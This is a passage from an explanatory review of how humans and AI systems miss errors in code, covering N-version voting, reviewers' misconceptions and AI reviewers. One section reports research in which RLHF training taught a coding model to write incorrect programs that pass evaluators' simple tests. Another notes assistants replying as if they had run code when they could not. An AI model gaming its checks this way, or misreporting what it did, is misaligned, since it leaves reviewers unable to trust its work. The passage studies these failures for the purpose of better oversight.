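effectiveness = (actual gain from voting) / (gain if failures were independent).

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
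| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. Adding two more programs hardly changed that proportion. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

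Of the model pairs, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, and groups of three programs drawn from them achieved an effectiveness of 0.59. But even the most reliable pair, gpt-oss and GPT-4.1-mini, got fewer answers entirely right than gpt-oss alone (97% versus 98%). Adding a weaker model to a strong one can reduce accuracy more than the added variety improves it.

### Different symptoms, same cause

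The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand, from 15 problems. In one problem, programs had to work out how values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

In another problem, 254 programs repeated a step up to *K* times instead of doing a single calculation, so they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and none of the strongest models made this mistake.

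The grid programs resemble those of the four students who compared cosines. In both cases, the authors made the same mistake, but their programs mostly failed on different inputs. Counting the inputs on which programs fail together will miss this similarity. That hardly matters to someone relying on a majority vote, because different failures can still be outvoted. It matters more to a reviewer, who reads the code and may accept the same flawed idea wherever it appears.

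### Students and agents, condition by condition

All these results compare students with students or models with models. We can at least compare students' faults with models' faults on the missile task, since both groups worked from the same specification.

| Condition | What it asks | Fault in students' programs | Fault in agents' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Are any three neighbouring points too spread out for a circle? | None described | Wrong formula for the circle's radius |
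| 3 and 10 | Do any three points bend away from a straight line? | Compared cosines, not angles | Measured the angle the other way round |
| 7 | Is any point far from the line through two others? | None described | Measured the distance to the segment between them |
| 8, 12 and 13 | Do any two spaced-out points meet certain limits? | None described | Left out a check on when the condition applies |
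| 9 and 14 | Do three spaced-out points fit in a circle? | None described | Used the circumcircle |

The students' programs may also have failed on the conditions where their column has gaps. The 1986 paper describes only a few of the 45 faults, and it does not identify which conditions the missing 180-degree case or the wrong array index affected. The cosine fault belongs to conditions 3 and 10 because no other condition mentions angles.

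The students' and agents' failures overlap most clearly on those two conditions. The students' programs lost information by taking cosines. The agents' programs, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the larger angle on the other side of the vertex with a correspondingly larger limit. Both methods would be correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding to a limited number of digits made them fail on angles very close to the limit.

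This could make a student's program and an agent's program fail on some of the same inputs, as happened with the different errors that Brilliant and colleagues found. But the overlap would probably be small, since four students made the same mistake about cosines and their programs rarely failed on the same inputs.

The faults also have little to do with aliasing or mutation. The programs read lists of numbers and calculate true-or-false results, so programmers have few reasons to share data or change it in place. The missing checks in conditions 8, 12 and 13 are boundary errors of a sort, because they involve inputs with too few points, and the students' wrong array index is a familiar mistake. But most of the described faults are mistakes in geometry or in handling decimal numbers.

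No one has measured the covariance between the human and agent difficulty functions, which would answer the question directly. Students tend to fail on the same inputs as other students, and agents on the same inputs as other agents, but both could be true even if the two groups found completely different inputs hard. Measuring the covariance would require running the 27 student programs on the agents' million inputs, if those programs still exist.

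## Do human reviewers miss the errors that models make?

The students and agents in the missile experiments wrote their programs separately, but a reviewer starts from the author's code and so has a chance to catch mistakes they might have made themselves. A reviewer who sometimes types `<=` instead of `<` by accident still knows the rule and may well spot the same slip in another person's loop. But the faulty loop looks correct to a reviewer who thinks that an array's last index equals its length.

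### From a shared misconception to a missed bug

A shared misconception lets a model's bug through only if several things happen.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The model writes a bug that fits a misconception | Researchers have found examples but seldom counted them |
| The reviewer holds that misconception | Researchers have tested many students but few professionals |
| The misconception makes the faulty line look right | Nobody seems to have tested this in code review |
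| No test, trial run or colleague exposes the bug | Some experiments let reviewers write and run tests |
| The reviewer approves the code | Several experiments have measured this |

Most experiments on code review give people code with known faults and count how many they miss, without first testing what those people believe about the programming language. No study appears to have measured reviewers' misconceptions and then checked whether they miss model-written bugs that reflect the same misconceptions. The detection rates below therefore indicate how often reviewers miss bugs, but provide little evidence about why.

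### Students looking for planted bugs

The largest count comes from a first-year course in C. MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Logic Errors*, showed 964 students three short functions that each looped over an array. Each function came in four versions: one correct, one with a wrong operator, one with a wrong expression and one that went out of bounds. Students saw one version of each function, described what it was for, and listed any errors, knowing that there might be none. Here is one of the faulty versions, slightly rewritten:

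```c
int largest(int nums[], int n) {
    int best = nums[0];
    for (int k = 1; k < n; k++)
        if (nums[k] < best)
            best = nums[k];
    return best;
}
```

The `<` in the `if` line should be `>`, so the function returns the smallest value instead of the largest. Only 28% of the students who saw this version reported the error.

Students found 34.5% of the bugs overall. They found about 30% of the wrong operators, and 35% and 38% of the other two types. The paper is inconsistent about the order of those two types, so it is unclear which figure is for out-of-bounds errors, but either way more than 60% of the students missed them.

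These rates probably understate the students' ability. The researchers counted blank answers as reports of no bugs, and blanks made up 483 of the 649 answers counted as right for the correct functions. Blanks were about as common for the faulty functions, where they counted as misses. Some of the students who left blanks may have looked and found nothing wrong, while others may not have tried.

On the same task, GPT-3 found 87.3% of the bugs and GPT-4 found 99.2%, though GPT-4 also reported errors, some as trivial as missing comments, in most of the correct functions. Newer models find simple boundary bugs just as reliably. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude detected all five textbook examples in every run, including an off-by-one error in splitting results into pages.

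The bug that students found most often (at a rate of 46%) was the only one that GPT-3 usually missed, catching it in 8 of 30 attempts. Nine bugs are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that students and GPT-3 tend to miss the same ones.

Students do better once tests have detected the bug. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students who used a model to write C programs. When the model's code was correct, the researchers' software replaced it with a version with an injected bug, such as a sorting loop that started at the wrong position. The students saw which tests had failed. They were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after an injected bug than after the model itself had written faulty code from their prompt. Small bugs like these may be harder to notice than to fix.

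### Graduate students writing checks

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) used the missile task from the previous section in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. They hired 24 computer science graduate students to write self-checks, code that looks for errors while a program runs. The students first wrote checks from the specification alone, then each read an existing program and added more checks.

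Some students were far better at this than others. Several potentially useful checks failed because students had put them in the wrong place, and many checks reported errors that did not exist. Combining checks based on the specification with checks based on the code was more effective than using specification-based checks alone.

Even so, the checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions of the program had missed on a million random inputs. A check can examine intermediate values in a calculation, while voting compares only final outputs.

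The students who wrote the checks had a similar education to the programmers, so they may well have shared some false beliefs about angles or rounding, but they still caught some faults. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that similar authors and reviewers are blind to each other's errors in general, but the researchers did not test whether the students missed the faults they would have made themselves.

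### What an AI label does to a reviewer

Reviewers of AI-written code often know that AI wrote it, which could affect how carefully they read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners with an average of seven years' industry experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Labels in some files attributed parts of the code to an invented AI tool, but people had written all of it. Some participants saw the label on lines that others saw without it.

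Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line segment. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take to mean that they read the labelled code no more thoroughly. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more carefully, which was only partly right.

Twelve of the 32 participants also said they had judged the labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer in the first group might be more likely to miss a boundary error in a tidy function. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure who found them.

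Other experiments, reviewed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labelled as machine-written. Tang and colleagues found that 28 students checked more, and in some respects performed better, when they knew that a model had written the code they were repairing.

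In the largest of these experiments, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that the difficulty of the code may matter more than who reviewers think wrote the revision.

To establish whether models' bugs are harder to notice than people's, an experiment has to hide who wrote the code and compare detection rates for real bugs of both kinds. None of these experiments did that, and an experiment on authorship labels can't answer the question.

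### Training a model to pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training could make a model's errors harder for people to catch. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely.

In the programming part of the study, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, judged whether a model's solutions to difficult problems were correct. They had ten minutes per program, could write tests and run the code, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after training.

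Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder with a reward that imitated human approval, rather than having people rate programs during training. They rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Evaluators' errors | Before training | After training |
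|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. Only about a third of the programs were correct, so evaluators who rejected every program would have been right about two-thirds of the time. After training, the evaluators were right less often than that.

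The reviewers put at least as much effort into checking programs from the trained model. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 before the model was trained, and wrote slightly more varied tests. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the trained model's programs, although with so few people the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues examined the programs and the evaluators' comments to see what training had changed. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some incorrect programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

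The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branches and loops. This made evaluators depend more on their own tests, which the model had in effect learned to pass.

Another change involved boundary errors. Evaluators often started by looking for code that might fail on edge cases. They easily spotted the problem in one of the original model's programs, which contained this line:

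```python
if b[i-1] == 25 and b[i-2] == 25:
```

Near the start of the list, this can try to read elements before the first one. After training, the model made fewer of these easily spotted errors, but its programs were wrong about as often.

The evaluators and the training both relied on a few easy tests, so programs that failed only on harder inputs got past both. This can happen without a shared misconception about Python, since the evaluators might have answered every question about lists and loops correctly and still accepted the same programs.

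### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. Most concern the other half of the study, in which models answered questions about long stories. The software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training made the answers much more accurate, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

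The programming half had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. The length limit may have led the model to write dense code, which would be harder for people to read.

Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply in the same document that such cut-offs are common in popular training software, though the largest AI companies can probably afford to avoid them.

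Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding models for being fully correct, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. If this training used the same cut-offs, which seems likely, the weak reward probably contributed more to this problem than the cut-offs did.

Though weakened, the programming result is still fair evidence that training against a weak check can make errors harder for people to catch. But the 18-point rise in accepted errors came from one small, old model and ten students, so it is a poor guide to current coding agents.

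### How selection can produce a shared blind spot

Training a model on human approval could leave mainly the errors that people miss, even if the model's errors were initially unrelated to people's misconceptions. Suppose a model makes 100 aliasing errors, 100 mutation errors and 100 boundary errors. Its reviewer misses 20% of the first two types but, because of a false belief about `range`, misses 80% of the boundary errors. Training discourages the errors that the reviewer catches. For simplicity, assume each round of training removes exactly those errors.

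| | Aliasing | Mutation | Boundary | Reviewer would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| After one round | 20 | 20 | 80 | 60% |
| After two rounds | 4 | 4 | 64 | 73% |

In general, if the model starts with *e*ᵢ errors of type *i* and the reviewer misses a proportion *m*ᵢ of them, the number left after *k* rounds is

*e*ᵢ × *m*ᵢᵏ.

The model began with no particular tendency toward boundary errors, but after two rounds, boundary errors made up 89% of all errors. If we compared the model and the reviewer at that point, they would seem to share a misconception.

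The total number of errors in the code has fallen from 300 to 72, a drop of 76%. But the improvement looks larger to the reviewer, who would have caught 180 errors at the start and now catches about 19, a drop of almost 90%.

Wen and colleagues' result was worse than this example because the total number of errors hardly fell. Their model seems to have replaced errors that people would catch with errors that they would miss.

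A reviewer's false belief could also introduce errors into the code. Someone who thinks that `range(n)` runs from 1 to *n* may reject the correct `range(1, n + 1)` in the belief that it goes one step too far, and approve `range(n)` instead. Training a model on that reviewer's judgements would reward the bug.

One person's misconceptions should matter much less when many people supply the ratings. If only one reviewer in ten holds the belief about `range`, the other nine will usually reject the faulty loop, so training will still discourage it. The errors that remain should mostly be ones that nearly everyone finds hard to see, whether or not they hold a false belief.

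Automatic tests filter errors in the same way, leaving the ones they don't catch. Reviewers who rely on similar tests will miss those errors too, much as the evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Too little time and too much code

Reviewers may miss errors because they are short of time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators used an average of 558 of their 600 seconds, so the limit probably stopped some of them from investigating further. The limit alone can't explain the rise in errors after training, since it was the same before and after, but more time might have helped people work through the less readable programs.

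The volume of AI-written code adds to this pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 proposed changes and 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached that goal and attributed about 90% of its changes to AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

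Although this could let more bugs through, the rate at which engineers reversed changes stayed flat, and so did the rate of later fixes. Perhaps the AI-written code was good enough to need less attention, or automated reviewers, which soon covered more changes than people did, caught the errors that people no longer looked for. The rates also exclude bugs that nobody has noticed yet, and with twice as many changes, a flat rate still means about twice as many reversals.

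Automated comments may not fully make up for hurried reading. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious issues they found.

### Trust in code that looks right

Reviewers may also miss errors because models write tidy, conventional code that reviewers trust too much. However, when Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones. If they were still uncertain about a change, 43.9% would withhold approval from an AI-written one and 19.4% from a human one.

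People don't always review the way they say they do. The eye-tracking participants spent longer on code labeled as AI-generated but did not read it in more detail. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company approved more changes without comment even as AI came to write most of the code. A reviewer can distrust models in general and still accept a function because it looks ordinary.

Some people trust an assistant because they misunderstand what it can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) found 450 conversations in which a user's request fitted at least one such misunderstanding, such as believing the assistant could run code when it could not. The assistants explicitly refused in only a minority of cases and sometimes responded as if they had complied. A person who thinks the assistant has run a program has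 less reason to test it, even if they know the programming language well.

### Missing context

Sometimes the reviewer can't tell from the code whether it is wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* gives the example of an insurance program that divides an annual premium by 365 when the industry's convention is to use the actual number of days. The arithmetic works, and a reviewer who doesn't know the convention has no reason to object. The choice between `<` and `<=` in the Gson bug raised the same difficulty.

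This problem may be worse for AI-written changes. A human author can usually explain why they chose a particular boundary, but the person who submits a model's code may not know the reason for it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). They use "reviewability debt" to mean the extra work reviewers face when a change lacks a rationale, evidence of testing or a clear owner.

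A careful reviewer and a capable model can both accept the same error because they lack context, even if neither has a false belief about the language. In a count of missed bugs, these cases would look the same as shared misconceptions, so an experiment would need to give reviewers a full specification to tell the two apart.

### How much a misconception could add

Misconceptions matter most where review is otherwise good. Suppose 10% of reviewers hold a false belief that makes them miss every bug of a certain type. Ten percent is about the share of students who thought that calling a function copies a list.

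| | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed by reviewers without the belief | 40% | 5% |
| Bugs missed by all reviewers | 46% | 14.5% |
| Share of missed bugs due to reviewers with the belief | 22% | 69% |

In the hurried team, correcting the belief would reduce missed bugs only from 46% to 40%, so giving reviewers extra time would probably help more. In the careful team, the same correction would reduce them from 14.5% to 5%. Misconceptions could therefore account for most of the remaining errors in a team that has already dealt with workload, testing and missing context.

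For now, the other explanations have better support than misconceptions do. Reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when code was complex, and evaluators accepted more incorrect programs after a model had learned to pass simple tests. It is plausible that misconceptions play a role, but this is a guess based on how people answer tracing questions.

A direct test would begin by giving reviewers questions like those in the SMoL Tutor to find out who holds which beliefs. They would then review model-written programs in which some of the bugs match those beliefs. People with misconceptions may be weaker reviewers in general, so the researchers would need to compare both groups on unrelated bugs as well:

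effect of the belief = (gap on matching bugs) − (gap on unrelated bugs),

where each gap is the miss rate of reviewers who hold the belief minus the miss rate of those who don't. If believers missed 80% of matching bugs and 50% of unrelated ones, while the others missed 45% and 40%, the gaps would be 35 and 10 points, and the belief would account for 25 points. Including similar bugs written by people, with the authors hidden, would also show whether models' bugs are any harder to catch.

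## Do AI reviewers make different mistakes from AI authors?

People miss many of the errors in model-written code, so software teams increasingly have a second model review it too. Models find short textbook bugs far more reliably than students do, and they don't get tired. But different models learn from much of the same text and code, so the reviewer may overlook the same errors the author tends to make.

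### Shared wrong answers on exams

The largest comparisons of models' errors use multiple-choice exams, where it is easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

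Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong.

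More accurate models also made more similar errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that on HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err. This rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy raises agreement by only 5 percentage points. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because when the official answer is wrong, two good models will both give the right one and be marked as making the same error.

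Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, CAPA. It uses the error consistency formula from the first section, but counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also defines observed agreement as the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. This avoids exaggerating small differences. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ, but each splits its probability almost evenly between them.

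The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose each gives the right answer a probability of 90% on questions with four options. Unrelated models would then agree on the right answer 81% of the time and on a wrong one about 0.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of about 81.3%. If the two models being compared agree 87% of the time, CAPA is (0.87 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.3.

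Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, their measure of how similar models' mistakes are, was higher in the more accurate groups. Models' answers were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

Models also tended to give higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine showed this tendency, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72b marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7b as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70b. On the multiple-choice version of the exam, Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

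### Why a different model family barely helped

One possible remedy is to choose a reviewer from another model family, such as Llama instead of Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 models from five families judge whether claims from five datasets were true. For each pair of models, they measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both accepted.

They read each model's judgement from the probability that it would answer "yes" and, separately, from a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect from the model's internal activity whether it is processing a true claim. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, false agreement was 13.3% using the models' answers and 9.1% using the probes.

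The probes made fewer errors than the answers, but their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers. The overlap expected by chance therefore fell from 9.3% of false claims to 5.4%, while the extra overlap due to correlation hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The table shows how this can happen, using invented error rates and the joint-error formula given earlier. In every row, the first model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims.

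| Second model | Wrongly accepts | Error correlation | Both wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

A reviewer from a different model family loses most of its advantage if it is slightly less accurate, while a more accurate reviewer from the same family does as well as the best alternative. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, so a modest drop in correlation could not reduce it much. False agreement also ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so measuring how often a particular pair errs together is a better way to choose a reviewer than going by family.

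### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers, which a team reviewing new code doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish the minimum number of shared errors without those answers. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

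Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and we can tell from the contradictions alone that it is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejected the true claim and so did not contradict itself. Without an answer key, those four look the same as cases where the models are right.

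With the models' answers, this minimum covered 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. With the probes, it covered 5% to 77%.

The method is least useful for detecting misconceptions. Two models that treat `range(4)` as running from 1 to 4 would both accept the claim that the faulty `factorial(4)` prints 24 and reject the claim that it doesn't, so their answers would be consistent but wrong. The method is better at detecting models that accept almost any claim.

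Gorbett and colleagues took their claims from fixed datasets on subjects such as arithmetic, general knowledge and film reviews. None of their models reviewed another model's work, a task in which errors might be more correlated.

### A second model reviews the first one's work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten were Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude itself in a new session, GPT-5.4, and two Gemini 2.5 models.

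The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error. Claude had only the finished work to review, so the fairest comparison is with the second and third rows.

| Reviewer | All work | Code | Tutorials | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, work only | 28.6 | 40.7 | 24.5 | 20.7 |
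| GPT-5.4, work only | 32.1 | 29.8 | 40.7 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.0 | 23.4 | 38.1 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.4, with the original request | 32.3 | 37.2 | 42.1 | 15.4 |

Claude was the best reviewer of its own code, though Song did not test whether the differences within each kind of work were significant. According to Song's records, Claude had planted the mistakes in this code on request. The result seems to contradict the idea that a model is blind to its own mistakes, but a model that recognises a deliberate error might still miss one it made unintentionally. A better test would collect the real failures of two models and have each model review both sets.

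Song also compared pairs of reviews. One Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85. But the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

It is less clear that the gain came from using different models. On the 29 pieces of work for which all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not significant. GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer than Claude. The scoring may also have been biased against Claude, because the software looked for Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's first 30 reviews were in English.

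A different model can also make mistakes of its own. Song attributed about 9% of the outside models' unmatched complaints to gaps or biases in their training. Most of these complaints were that a feature or tool did not exist, when the reviewer was probably just unfamiliar with it.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Errors that agents made by accident are a more realistic test. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches, or proposed code changes, that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests.

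The reviewers could read the whole project and run code. Shen and colleagues varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus | Medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus | High | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
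| Sonnet | Low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet | Medium | 33 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet | High | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku | Low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku | Medium | 35 | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku | High | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI review every change, and Zhang is a member of the project. Wang declares no competing interests. The result is unfavorable to such tools, so Shen and Zhang's involvement is not a strong reason to doubt it.

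The models tended to miss the same patches. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 13 in common, but they had 21. Differences between patches explained 56% of the variation in whether a reviewer caught the error, while differences in model and effort explained only 5%. Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict this if some patches are hard for every reviewer. All three models came from one company, so a model from another company might have missed different patches.

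Not every acceptance was an oversight, because in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect in its comments but approved the patch anyway. It may have treated the missing behaviour as outside the task, and this may sometimes have been correct. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, Opus later judged that the original issue didn't require what the stricter test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six, and had accepted just one of those when reviewing at medium or high effort. No person checked these judgements.

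Memorized fixes may also have led AI authors and reviewers to the same errors. Django is public, and when Shen and colleagues showed Opus only the text of each issue, it could often write the official fix from memory. At medium effort, Opus accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it recalled the official fix completely and 27% when it recalled the fix only in part. If the agents that wrote the patches remembered the same fixes, both they and Opus could have relied on a familiar solution without checking the details. But the issues whose fixes Opus recalled completely may have been harder to review.

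### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer can also err by rejecting code that works. In an early test, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the 164 reference solutions from HumanEval (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, 2025). GPT-4o recognised only 42% of them as correct, and Gemini 67%. GPT-4o's suggested changes made about 10% of the correct solutions fail the tests, and Gemini's about 12%.

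*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that asking for more detail made reviews less accurate. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the HumanEval solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, but 73% when it also had to explain any problem and fix it.

These rates depend on the reference solutions being correct, and Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that many weren't. In one of the three benchmarks that Jin and Chen used, the code meant to run the tests never called them. That benchmark's 533 entries also covered only 91 different tasks, so the same faulty solution could count against a reviewer several times.

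One task's reference solution has an off-by-one error. The task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the correct answer is 7, but the solution returns 6, and 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models, removed faulty entries, and later examined the programs labelled correct that reviewers had rejected. Of the programs that had passed the first round of checks, 79 had real defects. The table shows how often models rejected code labelled correct.

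| Models and labels | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, after the first checks | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include Java programs. The final rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs the models had rejected. Even so, much of the criticism that seemed excessive was correct. Farrag received no funding and declares no competing interests.

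The same models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. The bugs were in short functions with a clear specification, such as this one for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Claude Haiku 5.5 found that `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which calls itself with the same numbers forever. It proposed changing the last line to `gcd(b, a % b)`, which gives the correct answer, 7. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed the tests 93% of the time.

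The gap between 1% here and at least 45% in the Django study probably comes mostly from the choice of bugs. The Django reviewers saw an agent's patch only if it had already passed one set of tests, which removes many of the easy errors.

False alarms can make up a large share of rejections when most code is correct. If 10 out of 100 programs have bugs, a reviewer with Farrag's final rates would reject, on average, 9.9 of the buggy programs and 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be mistaken. Following its advice could then do harm, since 17.5% of the fixes that models proposed for code labelled as correct after the first checks failed the tests or did not run.

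Being able to run code doesn't necessarily prevent this. Farrag also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the GPT-6.2 Astra model. It caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 that the first checks had labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, which can't show that the original was wrong.

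### A different model, more effort or a better reviewer?

The Django study allows a rough comparison of these options on the same patches. The last row shows the results if a team rejects a patch whenever either reviewer does.

| Change | Extra wrong patches caught | Change in correct patches rejected | Extra cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise Haiku from low to high effort | 15 | +2 | 0.6 cents |
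| Raise Opus from low to medium effort | 11 | 0 | 5.1 cents |
| Raise Opus from medium to high effort | 1 | 0 | 2.6 cents |
| Use Opus instead of Haiku, both at high effort | 3 | −2 | 11.2 cents |
| Add Haiku at high effort to Opus at medium effort | 5 | +2 to +4 | 0.8 cents |

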